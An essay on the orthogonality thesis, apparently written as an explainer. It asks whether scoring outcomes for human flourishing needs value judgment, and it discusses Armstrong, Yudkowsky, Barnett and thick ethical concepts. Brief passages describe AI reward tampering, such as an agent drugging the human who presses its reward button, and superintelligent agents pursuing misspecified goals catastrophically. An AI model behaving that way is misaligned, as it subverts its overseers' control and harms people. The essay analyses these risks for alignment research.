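# Does judging whether a human goal has been met require value judgment?

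## The predictor, the search and the evaluator

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The standard statement is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which pictures intelligence and motivation as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. In this sense, a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay could be far more intelligent than any human.

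People care about the thesis mainly because they use it to support other arguments. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats it as a premise in the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic. According to that argument, training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have human welfare among its goals.

One defence of the thesis describes a mind built from two parts, one that forecasts what each action would lead to and one that scores the forecasts. It argues that the scoring part could favour any outcome, because nothing about forecasting determines what should score highly. The objection is that scoring some goals may itself require values. A simple mechanism can count paperclips, but judging whether human beings are flourishing seems to take an understanding of what is good for people, and perhaps some stake in it.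 If so, the defence may have assumed a mind with values in order to show how one could build a mind with any values.

### What the thesis claims

Nobody defends the thesis without qualification. Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex motivations, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even if they knew how to build the intelligent part. He thinks simple goals would be easier to build in.

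Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest defence by construction of the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and narrows it to the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. This excludes a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time. The restricted thesis therefore already limits how hard a goal may be to consult, though Armstrong sets that limit extremely high.

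In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. The weak form is only that, among all possible designs, there is an agent that pursues a given goal. The strong form is that such an agent also need not be twisted or inefficient, and is as tractable as its goal. To test this, he supposes that aliens offer us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a great many, and an agent that simply wanted paperclips would not need to do any thinking that we could not do for the money. The thesis does not cover goals that fail this test, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which nobody could do for any fee.

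### An agent built from parts

Yudkowsky reduces the paperclip agent's thinking to two questions of fact: how many paperclips would result from a given policy, and how to find a policy for which that number is high. Written out as a rule, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σ_w P(w | a) × U(w)

Here *w* is a possible outcome, meaning a forecast state or history of the world. P(w | a) is the probability that *w* comes about if the agent does *a*, and U(w) is a score for how well *w* meets the goal. For each action, the rule multiplies every outcome's score by its probability and adds up the results.

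The first of the three parts, the predictor, supplies P. It has no stake in the result and doesn't need desires. *Instrumental Divergence*, a philosophy paper on the same family of arguments, raises the possibility that a system could play chess, direct air traffic and compute digits of π without any desires, and the predictor is this kind of system. The evaluator supplies U by scoring outcomes. The search uses the other two parts to compute a total for each action and keeps the action with the highest total.

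A small example shows how they fit together. The search is considering two plans.

| Plan | Forecast outcome | Probability | Score U | Reversed score −U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 paperclips | 0.9 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| A | no paperclips | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2,000 paperclips | 0.5 | 2,000 | −2,000 |
| B | 100 paperclips | 0.5 | 100 | −100 |

Plan A has an expected score of 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. Plan B has 0.5 × 2,000 + 0.5 × 100 = 1,050, so the agent picks B. Putting a minus sign in front of U makes the agent aim for as few paperclips as possible. Plan A then scores −900 and plan B −1,050, so the agent picks A. The forecasts and the procedure for comparing plans are the same in both cases, and only the evaluator has changed. The intuition behind the whole argument is that intelligence sits in the predictor and the search, the goal sits in the evaluator, and a designer can change one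 without changing the other.

However, when outcomes are uncertain, the evaluator must specify how much better one outcome is than another, as well as rank them. Suppose it scores each outcome by the square root of the number of paperclips. More paperclips still score higher, so the four outcomes stay in the same order. But plan A now scores about 28.5 and plan B about 27.4, so the agent switches to A. A designer can stipulate these differences for paperclips, but not for goals that people already hold and can get wrong.

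### The empty column

Suppose the predictor and the search stay the same, but the goal changes to "human flourishing". The predictor might return the following predictions about two plans for a city's future.

| Plan | Forecast outcome | Probability | Score U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | People live to 95 and nobody is poor; most spend their days alone with entertainment made to suit them | 0.9 | ? |
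| A | The city stays as it is | 0.1 | ? |
| B | People live to 80, do demanding work that they chose, and often fail at it | 0.5 | ? |
| B | The same, with ten years of recession | 0.5 | ? |

The predictor can add any amount of detail, such as how long each resident sleeps, whom they call and what they would tell a pollster, but none of it supplies the score in the last column. The rule cannot choose between A and B until something converts each description into a score.

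Filling in the paperclip column also requires a conversion from the state of the world to a number of clips. When Armstrong posted a draft of his paper for comment in 2012, also under the title *General purpose intelligence*, one commenter pointed out that physics contains quarks and leptons but no high-level object called a paperclip. The conversion must ignore some differences, such as how the clips lie in the box, and respect others. A designer can write down a serviceable definition of a paperclip, and it hardly matters how the designer settles borderline cases such as a bent piece of wire, whereas judging the four futures of the city consists mostly of settling hard cases.

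Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on how to give brain-like AI systems good motivations, asks in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) what source code a programmer should write so that a system's overall goal is to support human well-being. He offers to explain how a system could exploit whatever the reader writes down. Yudkowsky raised a similar question years earlier about a proposal for machines that maximise human happiness. As Francis Heylighen recounts in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Yudkowsky asked what criterion the machine would use to check its success. If it counted smiles, the easiest way to get a high score would be to fill the universe with tiny smiling faces.

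The predictor might already contain an evaluator, since a system that forecasts human affairs well will presumably have some internal concept of flourishing, which people talk about and act on. Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* also explores this route, in which engineers locate the concept and then make it the system's goal. Byrnes asks how the engineers would know that the activity they had found stood for human flourishing, and not for a person saying the words "human flourishing", perhaps in a YouTube video. To answer that, someone must look at cases and judge which ones involve flourishing and which involve only the words. This is the same kind of work as writing a definition from scratch, though there is less of it.

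### How Armstrong fills it

Armstrong's paper describes several ways to attach a goal to an intelligence, and each needs an evaluator. He starts with ideal agents such as AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that would outperform every rival at collecting reward but that no computer could run. He writes that any "measurable" goal can be paired with a reward signal, which the agent receives when the goal is met. In a footnote to "measurable", he says that measuring a goal raises the symbol grounding problem (how symbols inside a system come to stand for things outside it) and similar problems, which the paper will ignore.

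Armstrong's 2012 draft claimed that any goal amounts to maximising some utility function, and that AIXI works with whichever utility function one plugs in. A commenter called this false because AIXI maximises a reward that arrives through a sensory channel and cannot directly pursue goals about the outside world. Armstrong thanked the commenter and, in the published version, changed "any goal" to "any measurable goal" and replaced the utility function with a reward signal. This fixes the mathematics but moves the evaluator out of the agent. Something must now watch the world and send the reward, and Armstrong does not say what.

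For human-level AI, Armstrong uses the example of a man with a gun. Someone with a gun at their head will do almost anything, using all the intelligence they have. The equivalent program contains a capable subsystem that wants above all to survive and a "gun wielder" that punishes or erases it when the goal goes unmet. The wielder "need not be particularly intelligent", since it only has to establish whether its goals are being met. A camera and a counting routine might be enough if the goal is paperclips, but if the goal is for the people of a city to flourish, establishing whether it has been met is the hard part. A companion example, in which a corporation pays its employees to do things they do not care about, has the same limit, because the resulting AI's goal is "anything measurable by the 'corporation'".

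The last device is the oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions accurately, including questions about what would follow from a decision. Armstrong attaches it to a human-level AI that has goal G. The AI asks the oracle what each action would lead to and picks the one that best accomplishes G, so the pair form a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who thinks superintelligence cannot be combined with some particular goal must therefore also think that oracles are impossible to build, which is hard to believe. This is a strong argument about superintelligence, but the evaluator is now a whole agent of human ability rather than a simple mechanism, and it already has goal G before the oracle is attached.

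Armstrong does suggest where such an agent might come from. Human motivations range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and he argues that if anyone has ever held a goal, engineers who can build human-level AI could build one that shares it, in the extreme case by copying that person's brain into software. They could then push the goal further, for instance by rewarding a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour. This seems a good answer for flourishing, since plenty of people want others to flourish and can roughly tell when they do. But it relies on a mind that already has the value, and to push the goal further, someone still has to judge which behaviour is more saintly.

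### The objection in steps

1. The construction yields an agent for any goal only if an evaluator for that goal is easy to supply.
2. To score outcomes for human flourishing, an evaluator needs rich judgment.
3. Judgment that rich already involves values or agency.
4. So, for goals of this kind, the construction presupposes what it was meant to show.

The objection is to the claim that one can always separate the intelligence from the goal. It is compatible with the existence of agents who pursue flourishing, and it doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser, since counting clips takes no rich judgment.

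A defender can reply to the opening premise that the evaluator need only be possible. On Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, agents are only as tractable as their goals, so if flourishing is hard to score, it is simply a hard goal. He qualifies his claim about niceness in a similar way, saying that designs for nice AIs exist to the extent that "nice" has a sense clear enough for a person offered a billion dollars to explain what being nice would involve. The reply has force, but it relies on the story about payment, which works differently for paperclips and for flourishing. People paid to make paperclips need only intelligence, while people paid to make others flourish would draw on everything they know and feel about what makes a life go well. It remains open whether a system without those feelings could do the same job.

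Rich judgment, in the second step, means more than knowing many facts. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), John Tasioulas describes ethics as concerned with what it is to live a flourishing life and what we owe to other people. If he is right, anyone who fills in the column for the four futures of the city has taken a position in ethics, even if unintentionally.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which makes two separable claims, one about agency and one about values. The claim about agency is that judging is itself an activity, since the evaluator has to decide which features of an outcome to look into, ask for more detail, compare cases and revise its view. An evaluator that does all this begins to look like an agent with its own search, which raises the question of what scores the options in that search. The claim about values is that nobody can apply the standard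 well without accepting it to some degree.

Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, goes further than the objection needs to. He argues that an intelligence cut off from values would be overwhelmed by possibilities because it could not tell which were relevant, and that no physical computer could work out a realistic utility function. He thinks the thesis does not apply to large language models, because they absorb human values and knowledge together from the same text. His impossibility claim concerns a system that tries to map and score every outcome, as the rule with the sum over all *w* requires. A working system would score only a sample. Heylighen would presumably answer that picking a good sample takes values, and if so, the predictor would need values as well as the evaluator. His argument is theoretical, with no experiment behind it.

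### Three senses of "goal-neutral"

The construction is based on the idea that the agent's parts are goal-neutral, meaning they would serve any goal equally well. "Goal-neutral" can mean different things when applied to an evaluator, and the objection seems stronger under some of those meanings than others.

"Neutral" can mean that the evaluator holds no information specific to a goal. No useful evaluator is neutral in this sense. Even a paperclip counter contains a definition of a paperclip, and without one it would have no basis for scoring one outcome above another. Showing that an evaluator of human flourishing is full of information about human beings establishes only a difference of degree between it and the counter. That difference may be enormous, but it doesn't contradict the thesis, which doesn't require that goals be simple to specify.

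In some designs, the evaluator can be replaced without changing the predictor or the search. Armstrong relies on this when he says that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true for an agent built around an explicit utility function, because a designer can substitute any other function. Not every design allows this. Yudkowsky notes that AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, can only have goals that are functions of its own sensory data, and that it would be hard to give it a goal about diamonds in the outside world. He adds that the thesis requires only one suitable design to exist among all possible designs.

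Or it can mean that the evaluator is not moved by the standard it applies. Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximiser that predicts with extreme accuracy what human beings will say and think about value, but keeps making paperclips. Armstrong describes a corporation that employs people to write emotional press releases they do not agree with at all. Both examples suggest that a mind can apply a standard without holding it. But Armstrong also remarks that a subsystem at all like a human being, made to serve goals under threat, would quickly adopt them as its own, and the threat would no longer be needed.

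By itself, the second step of the objection counts only against the idea that an evaluator holds no goal-specific information. To reach the conclusion, step 3 has to show that a flourishing evaluator is either not replaceable or not unmoved, which are separate claims. An evaluator could hold an entire library of human ethics, care about none of it, and be as easy to replace as the paperclip counter. The human-level AI that Armstrong attaches to his oracle, by contrast, does both the scoring and the choosing, and it wants G. To give that system a new goal, a designer would have to change the AI's own motivation or replace the whole agent with one that already wanted something else.

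## How much the evaluator must know about human values

An evaluator that doesn't care about human values still needs to know about them to judge whether a human goal has been met. Yudkowsky has argued since 2007 that judging most human goals requires a very large amount of this knowledge, and that people overlook this because they already have it. Since 2023 some of his critics have answered that large language models already contain most of it, and that a designer can get it by asking the model. If the critics are right, scoring outcomes for human flourishing still takes a great deal of information about people, but that information is now easy to supply.

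### Value-laden categories

The debate starts from a definition in Arbital's *Value-laden*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment that Yudkowsky largely wrote. It defines a category as value-laden when applying it reliably requires a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires, including how to use that information to work out the concept people intend. The philosopher David Hume distinguished claims about what is from claims about what ought to be, and people who apply a value-laden category use information from the "ought" side, whether or not they notice.

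The main example is a cure for cancer that should have no important side effects. If the cure raised a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, few people would mind. But if it raised serotonin by 5% and this significantly changed the patient's emotional state, most people would call that important. A predictor could forecast both changes and all their consequences exactly, including the change in mood, and still have no reason to rank moods above hormone levels. An agent could care about the hormone and ignore the mood without making a factual mistake.

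This last step relies on the orthogonality thesis, which Arbital cites as a premise. Yudkowsky therefore sees no conflict between the thesis and the claim that human categories contain a lot of information about values. He thinks the evaluator needs so much information because intelligence alone doesn't favour any particular goal.

"Poison" works in a similar way, though it sounds more like a term from chemistry. A system can learn from biological data what each substance does to the body. Calling a substance a poison adds that the effect is bad, and people disagree about some cases, such as vodka. Arbital warns that both kinds of knowledge feel like common sense, so people who see a system get better at biology may expect it to get better at knowing what to avoid. The distinction hardly matters for cyanide, since "kills in small doses" would be an adequate definition. It matters for substances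 that help some people and harm others, or that people take despite knowing the harm.

Even an engineering tolerance can depend on human values. Suppose someone wants a good-enough simulation of a particular human brain. Brains are almost certainly chaotic systems, so no simulation will reproduce the original's behaviour exactly. Some departures are harmless, while others amount to epilepsy or psychosis. "Good enough" means that using the simulation is worth about as much as using the brain, and an engineer can't use neuroscience alone to work out how much error that allows.

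The most awkward case is the word "person". Programmers who eat meat teach a system that rocks and shoes are not people, that cats are not people though people sometimes value them, and that Alice, Bob and Carol are people whom it should not kill. They tell it to ask about chimpanzees, dolphins and itself. They forget to mention a cryonically suspended brain, frozen in the hope of reviving its owner later. By many natural measures, a frozen brain is more like a rock than like Alice, so the simplest rule that fits the examples would probably classify it as a non-person. Arbital holds that avoiding harm to sapient life requires presuming that the brain is a person until someone shows otherwise. The system could not have learned the reason for that presumption from the examples, because the reason played no part in telling Alice from a shoe. An evaluator of whole futures would often have this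 problem, because many of the futures would be unlike anything in its examples.

### Complexity relative to a world model

Yudkowsky measures the size of the library by its algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of a thing. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself.

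An evaluator doesn't have to describe its goal from scratch, however. It receives outcomes from the predictor, so it can use any concept the predictor already has. The quantity that matters is therefore a conditional one:

K(U | M)

Here U is the scoring rule and M is the predictor's world model. K(U | M) is the length of the shortest program that computes U given M as input.

Under this condition, "count the paperclips" needs a much shorter specification. A world model good enough to run a factory will already have the concept of a paperclip, so the designer doesn't have to define it in terms of particle physics. The designer only has to write an instruction to find that concept and count its instances, and settle a few borderline cases.

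The description of "bad side effect" shrinks much less, at least if the model covers only the patient's body. Suppose the model tracks 1,000 variables. An instruction to watch all of them takes a few words, but specifying an arbitrary selection takes about 1,000 bits, one for each variable. What people care about isn't arbitrary, so the description could be shorter than that. But it would also have to specify how large a change matters, in which direction and in what circumstances, since a racing pulse is fine on a run and alarming in sleep. Arbital describes the result as a category with a wiggly boundary, which takes a long message to specify even in a language that already has words for thyroid and serotonin. "Bad impact" seems short to people because they already have the values it refers to, much as a one-line call to a large piece of software looks short to a programmer because the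 software has already been written.

All of this depends on what M contains. A predictor that forecasts only blood chemistry contains nothing the evaluator could use to identify what matters to people. A predictor that forecasts marriages, elections and lawsuits has to represent what people find important, because that affects how they act. With such a model, "important side effect" might have a short description after all, such as "whatever these people would call important". Such predictors are built from observations of humans, so this is consistent with Arbital's correct claim that no system could deduce human values before observing any humans. The designer would still have to find the right concept inside the model, which is the difficulty Byrnes raised, and decide whose verdicts count.

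### A broader and simpler category

Arbital suggests that a designer who can't specify which side effects are bad could use a broader, simpler category that includes them. The designer could tell the system to cure cancer with as few side effects of any kind as possible, and to check the remaining ones with a human operator. If "any impact" covers everything people care about, it doesn't matter that it also covers many other things. A larger category can be simpler to describe than a smaller one inside it. For example, a program that prints every possible book of a given length is short because it only runs through the combinations of letters, whereas a program that prints one particular book must contain that book in some form.

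Counting any impact reduces what the evaluator must know about human values, but it leaves some of the judgment to the operator. The 5% change in thyroid-stimulating hormone now counts as an impact, and so does every other harmless change. The system must either avoid these changes, which may rule out good treatments, or ask the operator which ones matter, which makes the operator the evaluator for the hard cases. The "any impact" standard also still requires some value judgment. When a treatment can lower one impact only by raising another, the system needs some way to weigh a change in a hormone against a change in mood. A cure also has enormous intended effects, because patients who would have died go on to work, marry and vote, and someone has to tell the system which of these effects it should not try to prevent.

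These drawbacks may be acceptable for a limited task. The method does not help when the goal is flourishing, because flourishing is itself an impact. Both plans for the city in the earlier example would change nearly everything about how its residents live. A rule against impact would favour leaving the city alone, and it gives no basis for judging whether long comfortable lives are better than shorter demanding ones.

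### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky tells a story about someone who leaves most of the library out. The story features the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device containing a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until the outcome specified by the user occurs. The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails has a 1% chance, a fair coin will end up tails 99 times as often as heads. The pump has no mind. In the terms of the construction, it is an enormously powerful search, and the reset probabilities are its evaluator.

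The user is in a wheelchair and can't go into a burning building to rescue their elderly mother. The pump doesn't accept instructions in English, but it has scanners and pattern-matching software. So the user holds up a photograph of the mother, selects her body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. If the user adds a rule against explosions, the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

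No list of rules of this kind would be long enough. People reject blowing up a building as a way to rescue someone inside because they foresee that the person would die, not because they have stored a rule against it. To write down all such reactions in advance, the user would need a table with an entry for every possible course of events. Yudkowsky asks how the user would rate a rescue in which the mother is badly burned, a giant purple monster terrifies her, the family dog dies, or every copy of a Bach fugue is destroyed. The rating might also depend on whether she had a terminal illness and would die within eighteen months anyway. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

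The story supports this conclusion only for a very powerful search. A human firefighter who hears "get my mother out" will consider a staircase, a ladder and perhaps a window, and the short wish is good enough for those options. Yudkowsky allows for this when he sets aside genies that are not very powerful or intelligent. How much an evaluator must know therefore depends on both the goal and the range of outcomes the search can find.

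Readers have disagreed about the story's purpose. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top saying that people were misrepresenting it as a claim that superintelligent machines would find human values hard to understand or predict. He says its point was the algorithmic complexity of human values, which bears on how much a designer must get a superintelligence to want. He also notes that the central example isn't an AI. One reader, reviewing the later controversy, found this account implausible and continued to read the story as a parable about AI. The dispute makes little difference for the evaluator, because the scoring rule has to contain the criteria on either reading. It matters more that the pump doesn't accept English. Yudkowsky stipulates this so that the user must express the wish as a physical measurement, but language models have made the stipulation look dated.

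### Asking a language model

In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that getting an evaluator had turned out easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected. By an evaluator he meant a function that takes an outcome and returns its value, in a form that people can inspect and use. A system's understanding of human values is not enough for this, because the system may lie about them or stay silent. Barnett claimed that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, at least when the outcomes were described in text. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He expected later models that handle images and other media to serve as an adequate "human value function",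 meaning one about as good as humans.

Barnett in effect suggests letting the evaluator call a language model without counting the model toward the evaluator's complexity. Human values may be as complicated as Yudkowsky says, but the instruction to call the model is short. One participant in the discussion wrote it as a line of code that asks GPT what is good. This doesn't show that values are simple, since GPT-4, as another commenter pointed out, is about a thousand times bigger than the human genome and has plenty of room for something complicated. Barnett agreed that the simplicity of values was not his main point.

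Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what humans would approve of. He argued that getting something into a system's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences, and that progress on prediction helps only in the way that smoother ball bearings would help someone building a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had never attributed the opposite view to MIRI, and that his claim was about having a usable function before anyone had built a superintelligence. A later reviewer of the post wrote that people in this circle knew in 2007 that a superintelligence could extract human values, but that this was no use to them because they expected it to kill them. By 2023, the reviewer wrote, they could get an approximate version of those values from a system that had not killed anyone.

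Both men seem to have a point on the historical question, and neither has persuaded the other. Their agreement is more useful for the orthogonality thesis. Both think that a good enough predictor of human affairs will contain the information that an evaluator of human goals needs. The amount of that information is therefore a weak reason to doubt that one can build an agent from parts, since one of the parts, the predictor, already contains it.

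Another critic argued that a short instruction is worth nothing, since "Dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also short and nobody thinks that it solves the problem. The critic is right that an instruction can be short because it leaves all the difficulty to whoever answers. Barnett's defenders replied that the phone call fails for reasons that don't apply to a language model. The stranger lacks the context, couldn't absorb it over the phone, and is slower and less intelligent than the system asking. A model that is part of the system already has the context and can answer as often as the search requires.

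A stranger on the telephone could serve as the construction's evaluator, though a slow one, but the stranger is an agent with values, a point neither side dwelt on. Anyone who used strangers to score outcomes would be relying on the kind of mind that the construction was supposed to explain. If a language model can give the same answers without having a stake in them, the construction no longer needs the stranger. That depends on whether the model can know a standard without caring about it.

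The remaining reply was that a model of this kind predicts verdicts and does not supply preferences. One of Barnett's critics argued that reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, because its forecasts fail, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A system could therefore become excellent at astrophysics and economics without coming to value human welfare. Others doubted that prediction and preference were so clearly separate in GPT-4, since people use it by having it act on its predictions of what they want. One asked how anybody could know that the model was "only" predicting. The reply does not seem to count against using the model as an evaluator, since an evaluator only has to return scores. It has more force against the whole agent, because someone must connect the search to the scores so that the agent pursues what the scores stand for. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky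 gave the example of an evaluator that consists of a human pressing a button. The agent might discover that it can get high scores by drugging the human.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, replied that he thinks the hard part is to identify concepts that remain worth pursuing when a very powerful system pursues them. A model that says to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre has shown some grasp of human values. But in his view, answers to ethical dilemmas don't show which concepts those are, even when a thoughtful person gives the answers. Barnett responded that ordinary people can presumably identify what is worth pursuing, and that GPT-4 can nearly match them. Soares denied that people can do this, at least directly or in a form that a designer could attach to a superintelligent search. He allowed that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, for instance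 by specifying a process for working out the answer. If Soares is right, a model that perfectly reproduced human answers would have the same limit.

Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-4, which makes Barnett's claim about fidelity easier to accept, but Soares had not contested it. When Barnett said that GPT-4 could nearly do what ordinary people do here, Soares replied that he saw no disagreement. He proposed a different test, though he thought it only loosely related to the ability in question. Developers would train a model on text from no later than 1990, or remove everything that the AI safety community has written, and then ask it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares did not expect upcoming models to arrive at anything like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought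 more clearly. An ordinary commercial model of 2026 is unsuitable for this test, however capable it is, because the internet text that developers train on contains many discussions of the proposal.

About a year later, Barnett stood by the post's content but regretted its wording. He now emphasized behavior, noting that language models usually do what the user meant and do not carry a literal reading of an instruction to an extreme. This is evidence against the idea that a machine would wreck the world through a misunderstanding. It is weaker evidence about evaluators, since a model could follow everyday instructions well and still score unfamiliar futures inaccurately.

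### Predicting a verdict and being right

Whether a person would call an outcome good is a question of fact. Researchers can describe the outcome to people, ask them whether it is good, and compare their answers with the model's predictions. But the respondents might be wrong about whether the people in that outcome are flourishing, which is a different question.

Let J(w) be the verdict that some group would give on outcome *w*, let Ĵ(w) be the model's prediction of that verdict, and let F(w) be how well people in fact flourish in *w*. The error of an evaluator that uses predicted verdicts as scores then has two parts:

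Ĵ(w) − F(w) = [Ĵ(w) − J(w)] + [J(w) − F(w)]

Better models shrink the first bracket but don't change the second, because the second measures how far the people themselves are from the truth. An evaluator with a perfect predictor would make exactly the mistakes that the group makes.

The formula also leaves a choice unstated, because J depends on whom one asks, what one tells them and when. Suppose the city's residents live to 95 and spend most of their days alone with entertainment made to suit them. A perfect predictor might return figures like these, which are invented.

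| Who gives the verdict | Share who call the outcome good |
|---|---|
| Residents today, after reading a short description | 40% |
| The same residents, after ten years of living that way | 85% |
| Visitors from another city, after a month's stay | 25% |

All three forecasts could be accurate, but the evaluator needs one score. After ten years, the residents know the life best, but the entertainment may have changed what they are able to want. The visitors are more detached, but they may still have their prejudices. A designer who picks one forecast, or averages them, is deciding which judgments deserve trust, and more accurate forecasts wouldn't settle that question. The instruction to "ask what is good" leaves out this decision, which is partly why it looked short.

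Yudkowsky's own example of the frozen brain shows the same gap. Unlike the classifier trained on rocks, shoes and Alice, a language model is trained on text that includes arguments about cryonics, so it may well predict correctly what most people would say about the brain. But most people might call it a dead body part, whereas Arbital's answer is that we must presume it to be a person. If Arbital is right, that majority verdict would be wrong, and a model that predicted it accurately would be wrong too.

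Barnett can reply that he promised only an evaluator about as good as humans. He thinks it unreasonable to demand more, and points out that Yudkowsky himself, in his essay, refers to the judgments that "you would make", which are presumably fallible. By that standard, predicted verdicts may be good enough for many purposes, including most decisions that people now leave to one another. The standard is harder to defend for a system that chooses among futures nobody has lived in, where people's first reactions are least reliable.

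A designer might try to close the second bracket by asking for the verdict people would give if they were wiser and better informed. Some philosophers would say that flourishing consists in this idealised verdict, so no gap would remain. But nobody can survey the idealised people to check predictions of their verdict. One commenter on Barnett's post added that the designer would first have to specify the improvement. There are many ways to make a person "smarter", which may lead to different verdicts, and a model choosing among them would have to rely on our inconsistent use of the word. "Wiser" is even harder to specify because the word itself is value-laden.

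## Whether flourishing can be described without evaluating

Words like "wiser" both describe people and rate them. Philosophers call such words "thick" and have argued for decades about whether someone could apply them using description alone. The predictor supplies descriptions, so if a descriptive rule determined which outcomes are cruel, or which people are flourishing, the evaluator could apply that rule mechanically. If no such rule exists, the evaluator needs another way to sort outcomes.

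### Thick and thin concepts

"Bad" expresses a thin concept, because calling an act bad evaluates it but hardly describes it. "Selfish" expresses a thick concept, because it also conveys that the agent put their own interests ahead of other people's. Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) for concepts such as courage and treachery, which apply only if the world is a certain way and usually give someone a reason to act.

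According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Samuel Scheffler observed that some evaluative concepts, including well-being, carry less description than "cruel" but more than "good". Flourishing presumably belongs with well-being. The word can apply to a child or a city but not to a knife, and it conveys little else about what the child or city is like. Someone judging whether a child is flourishing therefore has even less description to work from than someone judging whether an act is cruel, and cruelty is a better concept for testing the arguments.

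### The outsider

The best-known argument against a descriptive rule comes from John McDowell's *Non-cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). He was attacking R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, who thought that values are not features of the world that people detect. On their view, someone who calls an act cruel is doing two things: noticing an ordinary, non-evaluative feature of the act and taking an attitude towards it. McDowell calls the separation of these two things "disentangling". Later philosophers usually state the disentangling argument roughly as follows:

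1. If one can disentangle a concept into an attitude and a non-evaluative description that covers exactly the same things, then someone could learn what the concept covers without understanding its evaluative point.
2. Nobody could learn this without understanding the evaluative point, because they could not anticipate how competent users would apply the concept to new cases.
3. Therefore, one cannot disentangle the concept in this way.

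Suppose an anthropologist is studying a community that calls certain acts "lewd", and she can't see what anyone could have against sexual display. She records what people wore, how they moved and who was watching. Then a new dance arrives from abroad. According to the argument, she can't tell from her records whether the community will call the dance lewd, because she doesn't understand what its members thought was wrong with the earlier acts. Williams accepted the argument. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reports, he thought that she must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of the word, but he did not require her to share the community's outlook.

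Hare rejected the claim that an outsider could not anticipate new uses, because he thought the anthropologist could notice similarities between the old cases and the new one. He also thought speakers can remove the evaluation from a thick word by putting it in scare quotes or saying it in a certain tone, which suggests that a neutral word could cover the same things. Even if only people who already understand "lewd" can use it in scare quotes, there could be another way to learn the neutral word. Hare and McDowell's underlying disagreement is about what makes a new case similar to the old ones.

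### Shapelessness

McDowell's explanation is that the similarities are themselves evaluative, which would make the concept what philosophers call shapeless. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) defines a concept as non-evaluatively shapeless if no non-evaluative classification corresponds to it. If "cruel" is shapeless, cruel acts are united by being cruel, and even a very patient observer could find no further descriptive feature that unites them. This is a stronger claim than that English lacks a word for such a feature, since people could invent a missing word.

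Shapelessness is compatible with values depending on facts. Most philosophers on both sides accept supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. If two operations are alike in every descriptive respect, including the surgeon's motives and everything that follows, then either both are cruel or neither is. McDowell argues that supervenience doesn't guarantee that anyone could recognise the cruel acts as a group from their descriptions alone, because there might be a very long list of descriptions with nothing in common.

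One possible rule is that an act is cruel if it deliberately causes severe pain. This works for a boy who burns a cat for fun, but it fails for a naval surgeon who saws off a sailor's crushed leg without anaesthetic. If we add that the person must enjoy causing the pain, then a guard who leaves prisoners in a freezing yard because he can't be bothered to unlock the door no longer counts as cruel. If we instead make an exception for pain that is part of medical treatment, the guard counts as cruel and the surgeon doesn't. But if there was ether in the cupboard and the surgeon didn't use it because he was in a hurry, most people would call the operation cruel. They would change their minds again if he knew that ether would kill this patient.

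In *Thick Evaluation* (2017), Kirchin gives the example of a child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it may be cruel, but it may be kind if done to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it may be kinder to share the chocolate anyway. Kirchin thinks such reversals can continue indefinitely, and says that a concept may "outrun" any descriptive list of its past cases. A new act can combine features in a way that no case on the list does.

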